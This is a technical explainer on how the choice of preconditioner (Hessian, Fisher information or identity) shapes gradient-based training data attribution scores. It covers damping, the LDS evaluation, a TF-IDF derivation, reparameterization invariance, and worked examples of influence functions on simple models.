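# Hessian, Fisher or identity: the choice of preconditioner in gradient-based data attribution

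## Scoring training examples by their gradients

Data attribution traces a machine-learning model's prediction back to the training examples that contributed to it. For example, if an image classifier labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, its developers may want to know which training photographs led to that answer and whether any of them are mislabelled. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes attribution methods as taking a trained model and one output of interest, and assigning every training example a number that indicates how important it was for that output. This number is the relevance score. People also use these scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data and to decide which data to keep.

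Gradient-based methods compute the score from derivatives of the model's loss. The model's parameters θ are a long vector of adjustable numbers. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model does on an example z, which consists of an input and a label. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over the n training examples. The per-example gradient g(z) is the vector of derivatives of L(z, θ) with respect to θ, evaluated at the trained parameters. It points in the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers that loss.

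Now take the gradients of one training example and one test example. If they point in similar directions, a small step that lowers the loss on the training example lowers the loss on the test example too. If they point in opposite directions, the same step makes the test example worse, and if they stand at right angles it makes no difference to the test example, at least to first order. The dot product of the two gradients captures all of this in one number, but it ignores the rest of the training set. A step of a given length may leave the loss on the other examples almost unchanged in one direction and raise it sharply in another, and a single training example can shift the final parameters much further where the others put up little resistance. Many methods therefore put a matrix between the gradients:

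score(train, test) = g(test)ᵀ M⁻¹ g(train)

The matrix M, the preconditioner, has one row and one column for each parameter. Its choice gives the score its name:

- If M is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, the score is the influence function.
- If M is the Fisher information F, the average outer product of log-likelihood gradients when labels come from the model's own predictions, the score is the Fisher kernel. (The outer product of a vector with itself is the table of all products of two of its entries.)
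- If M is the identity matrix, the score is the plain dot product, or Grad-Dot.

Papers use different sign conventions for the score. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, measure how the test loss changes when a training example receives slightly more weight. This gives −g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(train), which is negative for a helpful example because more weight on it would lower the loss. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, drop the minus sign so that helpful examples score high, and the formula above does the same. Under this convention, removing a training example with a positive score should raise the test loss, and removing one with a negative score should lower it. Similarly, in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), removing an example with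 a positive score should reduce the model's confidence in its prediction. The Fisher kernel is the same whether it is computed from the loss or the log-likelihood, because switching between them flips the sign of both gradients and leaves their product unchanged.

Computing the test gradient also requires a label. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) uses the label the model predicted, since the goal is to explain that prediction. Koh and Liang use the test example's given label, so their gradient is that of its actual loss. For a misclassified image, the two choices give different gradients and can rank the training examples differently.

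### Eigenvalues and whitening

Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes the vector's direction. Along certain directions, called eigendirections, the matrix only stretches or shrinks the vector, sometimes also reversing it. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. All the preconditioners here are symmetric, and a symmetric matrix with p rows has p eigendirections at right angles to one another, which form a new set of axes for the parameter space. We write μ₁, …, μₚ for their eigenvalues.

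Each eigenvalue of the Hessian measures how quickly the slope of the average training loss changes as the parameters move along the corresponding eigenvector. This is the curvature of the loss in that direction. For example, the loss of a two-parameter model might form a long, narrow valley, with the trained parameters at the lowest point. If the eigenvalue is 100 across the valley and 1 along its floor, a step of length 0.1 from the lowest point adds 0.5 to the loss across the valley but only 0.005 along the floor. An eigenvalue of zero means that the loss has no curvature in that direction, and a negative one means that the loss curves downward, so the parameters are not at a minimum.

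The inverse matrix M⁻¹ has the same eigendirections, with eigenvalues 1/μ₁, …, 1/μₚ. If aₖ and bₖ are the components of the test gradient and the training gradient along the k-th eigendirection, the score becomes a sum:

score = a₁b₁/μ₁ + a₂b₂/μ₂ + … + aₚbₚ/μₚ

Agreement between the gradients counts for much more along flat directions than along steep ones. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the result as a dot product in a distorted space. If the preconditioner is the identity, every μₖ equals 1 and there is no distortion.

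Each term of the sum is also the product of aₖ/√μₖ and bₖ/√μₖ, so one can divide the gradients separately before comparing them. In matrix form, M⁻¹ is M^(−1/2) times itself, and

g(test)ᵀ M⁻¹ g(train) = (M^(−1/2) g(test)) · (M^(−1/2) g(train)).

Multiplying a gradient by M^(−1/2) is called whitening, a term from statistics for transforming a cloud of data points so that it has the same spread in every direction. The multiplication does exactly this to the training gradients when M is their average outer product, but the term applies more loosely when M is the Hessian. Because the preconditioned inner product of two gradients equals the dot product of their whitened versions, one can whiten the training gradients once, store them, and answer each new query with ordinary dot products. Choosing a preconditioner then amounts to deciding how much to stretch or shrink the axes of gradient space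 before measuring similarity.

Whitening divides by the square root of each eigenvalue, so every eigenvalue must be positive. The Hessian of a neural network often has eigenvalues near or below zero, which is one reason practitioners add a constant λ to every eigenvalue before inverting, a step known as damping.

### Where the scores came from

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied the influence curve, which is essentially the first derivative of an estimator with respect to the distribution of the data. It measures how far the estimate moves when a point x is given slightly more weight. The mean moves in proportion to its distance from x, so one extreme observation can move it arbitrarily far, while the median moves by a bounded amount.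 Statisticians who wanted to check regression models applied this idea to actual data by changing the weight of one case and tracking the fitted coefficients. Cook (1986) thought that the influence curve itself, which refers to an underlying true distribution, might hinder more than help in that setting. Koh and Liang start from the reweighting of cases and add a method for large models that requires only gradients and products of the Hessian with a vector, never the Hessian itself. Their derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, which deep networks do not have, but they argued from experiments that the scores remain informative.

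The Fisher kernel was developed for classification, not for predicting the effect of removing a training example. *Exploiting generative models in discriminative classifiers* (Jaakkola and Haussler, 1998) introduced it to measure similarity between objects such as protein sequences, which vary in length and do not come as feature vectors. The method starts with a probability model of the sequences and represents each sequence by the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. The Fisher information supplies the local measure of distance, which makes the similarity of two sequences independent of how the model is parameterized. A classifier then uses these similarities to classify new sequences.

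The identity was also used from the start. Jaakkola and Haussler judged the information matrix less significant than the gradients, and they used the plain dot product for their protein models, which had several thousand parameters. Replacing the Fisher information with the identity was the usual practice by the time of *Deep Fishing* (2015), which took gradient features from convolutional networks. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) later used the kernel to explain predictions. It treats two objects as similar if small changes to the fitted parameters affect the model's fit to them in similar ways.

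These two origins allow two views of the preconditioner, and which is right depends on what the score is for. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) treats the identity as a crude approximation of the Hessian, which one would use if possible. The Fisher information also fits this view. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for common losses, the Fisher equals the part of the Hessian that ignores the curvature of the network itself. Hanawa and colleagues instead compare all the scores as rival measures of relevance, without assuming that the Hessian is the standard for the rest.

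### Prediction and explanation

One use of a score is to predict how the model's output would change if the developers deleted a training example and retrained. That change is objective, although measuring it may take a lot of compute.

The other use is to give a person a reason for the prediction. Hanawa and colleagues study explanations that justify the label "cat" by pointing to similar training images that were also cats. They require an explanation to be faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reaches its output, and plausible, meaning it convinces the user. One of their plausibility tests checks whether the top-scoring training example has the same class as the test image, which requires no retraining.

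A score can forecast the effect of retraining well but explain a prediction badly, or the reverse. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found training images of a 7 that harmed the prediction on a test image of a 7. A negative score for such an image is correct as a forecast of retraining, but few people would think to count a 7 as evidence against a 7. If the training set instead contains a hundred near-copies of the test image, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing because ninety-nine remain. A score that forecasts single deletions well should therefore be close to zero for each, even though any of the hundred would serve as an explanation. Park and colleagues similarly criticise judging attribution methods by their top-ranked images, because the judgement is subjective and visual similarity does not fully capture how one image affects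 the model's behaviour on another.

### Measuring scores against retraining

The most direct test of a forecast is to retrain without one example and measure the change in test loss, which is called leave-one-out retraining. The change is L(test, θ₋ⱼ) − L(test, θ), where θ₋ⱼ denotes the parameters after training without example j. It is positive for a helpful example, in line with the sign convention above. Under the assumptions of Koh and Liang's derivation, the score with the inverse Hessian, divided by n, approximates this difference.

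Computing the true leave-one-out effects of all n training examples takes n + 1 training runs, which is infeasible for most networks. These effects are also hard to measure, because removing one example among a million shifts a prediction very little, while two runs on identical data can differ noticeably if they start from different random parameters or use the data in a different order. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes much of the apparent error of influence functions on the leave-one-out test to this randomness. Sindlinger and colleagues add that leave-one-out effects tend to miss what groups of examples do together, as with the hundred near-copies.

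Park and colleagues proposed a measure that changes many examples at once, the linear datamodelling score (LDS). For a given attribution method, one computes it as follows:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training set, each with the same fraction α of the examples.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output on the test example. With the sign convention used here, the output should rise as the prediction improves; the log-probability of the label will do.
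3. For each subset, add up the relevance scores of the examples in it. The sum is the method's forecast for that subset.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the m outputs and the m forecasts. It is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other test examples, with the same retrained models, and average the correlations.

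Suppose four training examples have scores 3, 1, 0 and −2. Summing the scores in each subset gives a forecast of 4 for the first and second examples, 1 for the first and fourth, and −2 for the third and fourth. If the models retrained on these subsets assign log-probabilities of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.9 to the correct label, respectively, the forecasts and log-probabilities put the subsets in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. Swapping the first two log-probabilities would lower the correlation to 0.5.

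According to Park and colleagues, 100 to 500 retrained models are enough in practice, and the same models can be used to evaluate every method being compared. This takes far less compute than one run per training example, but still a lot for a large network. Another approach skips the gradients and fits the scores directly to the outputs of retrained models by regression. These scores predict very well, but fitting them may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs, so they are mainly a reference for how well methods that need less compute might do.

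Step 3 of the LDS assumes that the effect of a group is the sum of the effects of its members. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) states this assumption explicitly for both classical influence functions and its own variant, which treat the model's output as linear in the set of training examples. Near-copies violate this assumption, since removing one may have no effect while removing all of them may have a large one. The random subsets also leave out a sizeable share of the data, whereas the inverse Hessian is derived for an infinitesimal change in the weight of one example. A low LDS can therefore come from a poor preconditioner or from the failure of additivity, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

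Spearman's correlation depends only on rank order, so multiplying M by a positive constant doesn't change the LDS. Two preconditioners can have different LDS values only if they differ in their eigenvectors or in the ratios among their eigenvalues.

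## How an inverse matrix reorders the scores

The score is a sum over the eigenvectors vₖ of M. Each term aₖbₖ/μₖ is the product of the training and test gradients' components along vₖ, divided by the eigenvalue μₖ. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the division changes how much each term counts but not its sign. Rankings change because some training examples agree with the test example mainly along steep directions, where μₖ is large, and others mainly along flat ones, where it is small.

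### A two-parameter example

Suppose a model has two parameters and M is the diagonal matrix diag(100, 1). The loss is steep along the first parameter and flat along the second. The test gradient is (10, 1), and three training examples have gradients A = (8, 0), B = (0, 3) and C = (4, 1.5).

The raw dot products are 10 × 8 + 1 × 0 = 80 for A, 10 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 for B, and 10 × 4 + 1 × 1.5 = 41.5 for C. Each raw cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths. The test gradient has length √101 ≈ 10.05, and the training gradients have lengths 8, 3 and √18.25 ≈ 4.27.

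Whitening divides the first component of every gradient by √100 = 10 and the second by √1 = 1. The test gradient becomes (1, 1), with length √2 ≈ 1.41. The whitened training gradients have lengths 0.8, 3 and √2.41 ≈ 1.55.

| Example | Raw gradient | Raw dot product | Raw cosine | Whitened gradient | Whitened dot product | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 0) | **80** | **0.995** | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.707 |
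| B | (0, 3) | 3 | 0.100 | (0, 3) | **3** | 0.707 |
| C | (4, 1.5) | 41.5 | 0.967 | (0.4, 1.5) | 1.9 | **0.865** |

A ranks first under both raw scores, B under the whitened dot product, and C under the whitened cosine. The test gradient's component in the first direction is ten times its component in the second, but the loss is also much steeper in the first direction. Whitening makes the two components equal, and B then has the highest dot product because its gradient is long in the direction that whitening does not change.

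No preconditioner could have ranked C first by dot product. C's gradient is the average of A's and B's, and the score is linear in the training gradient, so C's score is always halfway between theirs. C ranks first only when the scores are normalized to remove the effect of gradient length, which also keeps examples with unusually long gradients from ranking first in every list.

### Steep directions are mostly shared ones

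The Fisher information is an average of outer products of gradients, so its eigenvalue μₖ is the average squared component of those gradients along vₖ. The same is true of the empirical Fisher, which uses the training labels. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. If every gradient has a component of 1 along vₖ, the eigenvalue is 1. If one gradient has a component of 10 and the other 999 have none, the eigenvalue is 100/1,000 = 0.1. An eigenvalue is usually large because many examples have gradients with a component along that direction, although a few very large gradients can have the same effect. This also applies to the Hessian to the extent that it resembles the Fisher.

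Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, contrast the inverse with principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing data. Principal component analysis keeps the directions along which the data vary most and discards the rest, whereas the inverse nearly removes the top directions and keeps the others. Klochkov and Liu suggest that in a language model the top directions may carry general coherence, sentence structure and keywords, while directions with small eigenvalues may carry more specific content. They illustrate this guess with ten pairs of paraphrased sentences.

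Work on memorization provides firmer evidence. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly different inputs activate steep and flat directions in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They estimated curvature with K-FAC, which approximates the Fisher information of each weight matrix by combining two much smaller matrices. At one layer, memorized text produced 23.1% larger activations than other text along the flattest half of the directions, while other text produced 26% larger activations along the steepest tenth. In an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels randomized, the last layer's activations along the steepest tenth were more than twice as large for clean examples as for memorized ones.

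Earlier studies had linked memorized examples to sharp curvature, which seems to contradict this. Merullo and colleagues reconcile the two findings by explaining that the loss on each memorized example curves sharply, but in its own direction, so averaging over many examples leaves all those directions flat. The same thing happens to the lone gradient among 1,000 in the calculation above.

They then edited the network's weights to keep only the steep directions. The edited model recited far less memorized text and got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, while its logical reasoning stayed about the same. A matrix that enlarges flat directions should therefore bring out training examples that share something particular with the test example, such as a fact. This is an inference, since the experiments did not involve attribution. The flat directions also contain memorized random labels,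 so an inverse can enlarge noise along with facts.

Another reason to shrink steep directions, when the aim is to forecast retraining, is that the other examples limit changes in those directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which applies influence functions to choosing data for steering a language model's activations, explains that the inverse gives less weight to directions in which small parameter changes would strongly alter the model's predictions on reference data.

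### Damping as a dial

Damping replaces M with M + λI, where I is the identity. The eigenvectors stay the same, and the weight on direction k becomes 1/(μₖ + λ). Setting λ = 0 gives full whitening. When λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, all the weights are close to 1/λ, so the preconditioner is effectively a multiple of the identity and the ranking is the same as for Grad-Dot. In between, λ acts as a soft threshold. Directions with eigenvalues much larger than λ keep a weight of about 1/μₖ, while those with eigenvalues much smaller than λ all get about 1/λ.

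In the two-parameter example, A scores 80/(100 + λ) and B scores 3/(1 + λ). These scores are equal when 80(1 + λ) = 3(100 + λ), which gives λ = 220/77 ≈ 2.86. Beyond that value, A overtakes B.

| λ | Weight on first direction | Weight on second direction | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 1.0000 | 0.800 | 3.000 | 1.900 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.5000 | 0.792 | 1.500 | 1.146 |
| 2.86 | 0.0097 | 0.2593 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
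| 10 | 0.0091 | 0.0909 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 | 0.073 | 0.003 | 0.038 |

Damping shrinks scores along flat directions first, so as λ goes from 0 to 10, B loses more than nine tenths of its score while A loses less than a tenth.

The same arithmetic applies to large networks. For OPT, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, Klochkov and Liu estimated the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix at about 780 and the mean at about 0.0000093. They set λ to 5. The eigenvalues are all nonnegative and add up to about 12,000, so at most about 2,400 of them can exceed 5. The other directions, more than a billion, get weights between 1/10 and 1/5, which differ by at most a factor of two. The steepest direction gets a weight of about 1/785. This much damping makes the inverse close to the identity, except that it suppresses a few thousand steep directions.

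Damping can also erase the effect of the matrix. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which traces the outputs of a vision-language model to training samples, tried an empirical Fisher built from 32 gradients in a space of about 600 million dimensions. Such a matrix has at most 32 non-zero eigenvalues, and in all other directions the damped weight is exactly 1/λ. The 32 gradients were nearly at right angles to one another, with a mean cosine of −0.002, and together they covered very little of the test gradient. Preconditioning therefore hardly changed the test gradient's direction, with an alignment of 0.987 between the original and preconditioned versions. "Fisher" scores computed under such conditions are mostly raw gradient products. The inversion was numerically stable, but mainly because damping dominated nearly every direction.

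There are several ways to interpret λ, and the interpretation affects how one chooses it. The simplest is as a penalty on moving the parameters. Adding (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² to the training loss, where θ* are the trained parameters, adds λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so a damped score approximates retraining with this penalty. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* derives the same formula from a probability distribution over parameters. If a quadratic term keeps that distribution near the trained model, the leading term of the paper's score is the damped influence function, and λ is the strength of the quadratic term.

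A third interpretation comes from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), which follows an example's effect through the steps of training. The result behaves like a damped inverse with λ = 1/(step size × number of steps), so longer training means less damping. With a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, λ would be 0.01.

Damping does not always make the Hessian safe to invert. If an eigenvalue is −3 and λ is 2.9, the weight is 1/(−0.1) = −10, which is large and has the wrong sign. Klochkov and Liu note that negative eigenvalues in trained networks are not necessarily small. This is a reason to use the Gauss-Newton matrix instead, which is the part of the Hessian left when the network is treated as linear in its parameters. For the usual losses, its eigenvalues are never negative, so adding any positive λ makes it invertible.

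Values of λ from different papers are also hard to compare, because the loss may be averaged or summed over the n training examples. Summing makes the eigenvalues n times as large, so the same λ does 1/n as much damping. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports its values for the averaged loss and notes that the published code for TRAK, Park and colleagues' method, adds λ to the matrix for the summed loss. With 50,000 training examples, λ = 1 for the averaged loss is equivalent to λ = 50,000 for the summed loss.

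The amount of damping can affect how well the scores predict the results of retraining. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, restricted the inverted gradient to directions with different levels of curvature. They found the low-curvature part, which heavy damping suppresses most, essential for good influence estimates, even though any single flat direction contributes little to the loss. They also point out that stopping an iterative solver too early adds unintended damping, mostly in the flat directions.

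### The bag-of-words model and TF-IDF

There is one model for which the inverse can be worked out by hand, and it gives a formula that search engines have used for decades. TF-IDF scores the similarity of two documents by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. TF, the term frequency, is the share of a document's words that are the term t. DF, the document frequency, is the share of documents that contain t at least once. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is usually the logarithm of 1/DF. Klochkov and Liu use the square root of 1/DF instead, which turns the similarity of documents d₁ and d₂ into

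Σₜ TF(t, d₁) · TF(t, d₂) / DF(t).

They derive nearly the same expression from influence functions. The bag-of-words model ignores word order and draws each word independently, with probability pₜ = exp(xₜ)/Σₛ exp(xₛ). The xₜ are its parameters, one per term. The derivation assumes that all documents have the same length, L words, and goes as follows:

1. The gradient of log p(d) has the component L(TF(t, d) − pₜ) for term t. This is the number of times the word occurs minus the number of times the model expects.
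2. The Hessian of the average loss is L(diag(p) − ppᵀ), where p is the vector of word probabilities. It does not depend on which words the documents contain, so it equals the Fisher information, and the influence function and the Fisher kernel coincide.
3. The Hessian has one zero eigenvalue, because adding the same constant to every xₜ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Klochkov and Liu therefore add damping and let λ shrink to zero.
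4. The components of each gradient sum to zero, so the gradients have no part along the direction with the zero eigenvalue. For such gradients, the inverse simply divides the component for term t by L·pₜ.
5. Multiplying out gives L(Σₜ TF(t, d₁) · TF(t, d₂)/pₜ − 1). The factor L and the −1 are the same for every pair of documents and don't affect the ranking.
6. A document contains the term t with probability 1 − (1 − pₜ)ᴸ, which is about L·pₜ when the term is rare. Up to a constant factor, 1/pₜ is then 1/DF(t), and the sum is the TF-IDF similarity.

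Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.05 and "photosynthesis" a probability of 0.00001, and two 100-word documents each contain "the" ten times and "photosynthesis" once. The gradient components are 5 for "the" and about 1 for "photosynthesis", so "the" contributes 25 to the raw dot product and "photosynthesis" contributes about 1. The inverse matrix divides the first contribution by 100 × 0.05 = 5 and the second by 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001, so "the" then contributes 5 and "photosynthesis" about 1,000.

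The match with standard TF-IDF is inexact, because it needs a square root in place of the logarithm and because the approximation in step 6 fails for words that appear in almost every document. An earlier paper, *Deriving TF-IDF as a Fisher Kernel* (Elkan, 2005), started from a different document model, which allows for burstiness, the tendency of a word that has appeared once to appear again. Its Fisher kernel also has components resembling TF and IDF. In nearest-neighbour classification of documents, this kernel did better than alternative kernels, but plain TF-IDF did better still. The derivations give a reason to use inverse weighting on word counts, but they don't show that the exact inverse works best.

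### Changing the parameters

The same model can be parameterized in many ways. Suppose we store the first parameter of the two-parameter example as φ₁ = 10θ₁ and have the network divide it by ten before use. Every prediction stays the same. But a step of 1 in φ₁ moves θ₁ by 0.1, so the first derivative with respect to φ₁ is a tenth of the one with respect to θ₁, and the second derivative is a hundredth.

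After the rescaling, the test gradient is (1, 1), the training gradients are A = (0.8, 0), B = (0, 3) and C = (0.4, 1.5), and M is diag(1, 1). With this M, the scores are still 0.8, 3 and 1.9. With the identity as preconditioner, the scores change from 80, 3 and 41.5 to these same values, so the top example switches from A to B although the model has not changed. This particular rescaling factor turned M into the identity, so it had the same effect as whitening.

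The general rule follows from the chain rule. If θ is a smooth, invertible function of new parameters φ, let J be the matrix of derivatives of θ with respect to φ. Every gradient g becomes Jᵀg. If M becomes JᵀMJ, the score in the new parameters is

g(test)ᵀ J (JᵀMJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ g(train) = g(test)ᵀ J J⁻¹ M⁻¹ (Jᵀ)⁻¹ Jᵀ g(train) = g(test)ᵀ M⁻¹ g(train).

Not every preconditioner M becomes JᵀMJ. The Fisher information does, because it averages outer products of gradients, and each outer product picks up a Jᵀ on the left and a J on the right. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) shows that the Gauss-Newton matrix and the empirical Fisher do too. The identity stays the identity instead of becoming JᵀJ.

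Martens finds that a change of parameters adds an extra term to the Hessian, which multiplies the gradient of the training loss by the second derivatives of the change. The term vanishes if the change is linear, as in the rescaling above, or if the gradient is zero, as it is at a minimum. For example, if θ = exp(φ), and the training loss has a second derivative of 3 with respect to θ at θ = 2, then its second derivative with respect to φ is 2² × 3 = 12, plus 2 times the first derivative with respect to θ. If the product of the test and training gradients is 6 in θ, it is 6 × 2² = 24 in φ. When the first derivative of the training loss is zero, the score is 6/3 = 2 in θ and 24/12 = 2 in φ. If training stopped early, where the first derivative with respect to θ is 1, the score is still 2 in θ but 24/14 ≈ 1.71 in φ. Hessian scores from a network that has not converged therefore depend on how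 the network is parameterized.

Damping breaks the invariance for every one of these matrices, because λI does not change with the parameters. At λ = 10 in the original parameters, A scores 80/110 ≈ 0.727 and B scores 3/11 ≈ 0.273. After the rescaling, A scores 0.8/11 ≈ 0.073 and B still scores 0.273, so B now ranks first. No amount of damping can put A first in the new parameters, since M is already the identity and adding λI only multiplies it by a constant. The ranking changes because the spring in the penalty interpretation depends on how far the parameters move in their current units. Replacing λI with λJᵀJ would restore the original scores, but this requires knowing which parameterization to treat as the original.

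Approximations also weaken the guarantee. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) states that the exact Fisher score is invariant under any smooth, invertible change, but proves this for its own approximate method only when the change multiplies each layer by a constant. Zero eigenvalues, which are common in networks with redundant parameters, cause a similar problem. They are usually handled with the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros at zero. As *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) points out for parameter updates, the pseudo-inverse selects the shortest of many equivalent steps, and which step is shortest depends on the coordinates. This does not affect a relevance score if neither gradient has a component along the directions with zero eigenvalues, as in the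 bag-of-words model. However, a test gradient may well have such a component when M is computed from a small sample of training examples.

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) argues that invariance is not enough to justify choosing the Fisher information. Any matrix, including the identity, gives invariant results if we explicitly transform it when we change the parameterization, and a family of matrices besides the Fisher transforms correctly automatically. A score that changes with the parameterization is a poor guide to what depends only on the model's predictions, but it may still reflect how a particular network was trained, because ordinary gradient descent also takes a different path when a parameter is rescaled.

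## The Hessian and the effect of removing an example

The score estimates how the loss on a test example would change if the model were retrained with slightly more or less weight on one training example. The inverse Hessian comes from the short derivation of this estimate, and neural networks violate an assumption at nearly every step of that derivation.

### From a weight to a score

Let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples and θ* the parameters that minimize it. Koh and Liang give one example z an additional weight ε, so that training minimizes

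R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

The minimizing parameters now depend on ε, so we write them as θ(ε). With ε = 0 they are θ*. With ε = −1/n the additional term cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to removing z from the training set. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0 for every ε. This is the stationarity condition. Writing θ(ε) as a function assumes that each ε has a unique minimum, which strict convexity guarantees. Setting the gradient to zero also assumes that training ran until it reached that minimum.
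2. Differentiate the condition with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term gives H · dθ/dε and the second gives g(z), so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g(z). This assumes that the loss has second derivatives and that the Hessian is invertible.
3. By the chain rule, the test loss changes at the rate g(test)ᵀ dθ/dε = −g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).
4. Multiply this rate by −1/n to get from an infinitesimal change to a removal. The result is L(test, θ₋z) − L(test, θ*) ≈ (1/n) g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z). This assumes that the perturbation is small enough for the test loss to change in a straight line between ε = 0 and ε = −1/n.

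The right-hand side is the relevance score divided by n.

### Removing a number from a mean

A simple test is to estimate one number θ from the four values 1, 2, 3 and 10, with the loss ½(θ − x)² for each value x. The best θ is the mean, 4. Every example's loss has a second derivative of 1, so H = 1. At θ = 4 the gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing 10 changes the estimate by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. The actual estimate without 10 is the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2.

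This loss has a unique minimum, we computed it exactly, and H is invertible, so the error can only come from the size of the perturbation. Removing 10 also removes its curvature. The three remaining losses, each still weighted by 1/4, have a curvature of 3/4. Dividing −1.5 by 3/4 gives −2, the true change. In their derivation, Koh and Liang first invert H plus ε times the second derivatives of the removed example's loss, then drop the second part because it contributes only higher-order terms in ε. With four data points, that part is a quarter the size of H.

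| Number removed | Gradient at θ = 4 | Predicted estimate | True estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.75 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.50 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.25 | 4.33 |
| 10 | −6 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

Every true change is 4/3 of the predicted one, so the formula underestimates the changes but puts them in the right order. For n numbers the factor is n/(n − 1), which is about 1.001 for a thousand numbers. In least-squares regression the factor differs between examples. It is 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that is high for unusual inputs. The formula therefore underestimates the effect of removing an example by the largest factor when its input is most unusual, and this can change the order.

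Approximating the test loss linearly adds another error. Suppose the test value is 5. Removing 10 moves θ from 4 to 2 and raises the test loss from 0.5 to 4.5, an increase of 4. The formula predicts an increase of (−1)(−6)/4 = 1.5. Even if the estimate θ = 2.5 were right, the loss would rise by 2.625, to 3.125. The formula predicts less because it follows the tangent of the test loss, which curves upward.

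These errors become small when the dataset is large and the loss is convex. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They took a misclassified test image and removed each of the 500 training images with the largest scores in turn, retraining each time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

They also tried a linear support vector machine, whose loss consists of two straight pieces that meet at a kink. The second derivative is zero on both pieces, however close an example is to the kink, and the formula greatly overestimated the changes. When they computed the scores from a smoothed version of the loss, the correlation with retraining was 0.95. ReLU activations also consist of straight pieces, so networks that use them have similar kinks.

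### Negative and near-zero eigenvalues

If every eigenvalue of H is positive, an example's score with itself, g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z), is positive whenever its gradient is not zero. Removing such an example therefore raises the predicted loss on it. Koh and Liang used this self-score to find errors in a spam dataset after flipping 10% of the labels. Checking the emails with the largest self-scores first corrected the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest training loss first.

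If the Hessian H has a negative eigenvalue, an example's score with itself can be negative. With H = diag(1, −0.1), an example with the gradient (0, 1) has a self-score of 1/(−0.1) = −10. The formula therefore predicts that removing the example lowers the loss on it, so the example counts as harmful to itself. Two different examples with this gradient also count as harmful to each other, although a small gradient step on either one lowers the loss on both.

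The sign is wrong because the stationarity condition also holds at the top of a ridge. Along the second direction, the average loss is −0.05θ₂², and the additional weight adds εθ₂. The derivative, −0.1θ₂ + ε, is zero at θ₂ = 10ε. If ε is positive, the loss on the example is higher at this point than before, so the formula predicts that more weight on the example raises its loss. Gradient descent starting from θ₂ = 0 instead moves in the negative direction, which lowers the loss on the example, and keeps moving that way.

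A positive eigenvalue near zero inflates the self-score without changing its sign. If the second eigenvalue is 0.00001, the self-score is 100,000. With 1,000 training examples, the formula predicts that removing this example moves the parameter by 100 and raises the loss by 100. The slope and curvature at θ* are not enough to justify extrapolating that far. The flat direction can dominate the self-score even when the gradient points mostly in other directions. A component of 0.01 along it contributes 0.0001/0.00001 = 10 to the self-score, ten times as much as a component of 1 along a direction with an eigenvalue of 1.

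A Hessian with a zero eigenvalue has no inverse. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found several zero and near-zero eigenvalues in a toy model and made its damping proportional to the largest absolute eigenvalue.

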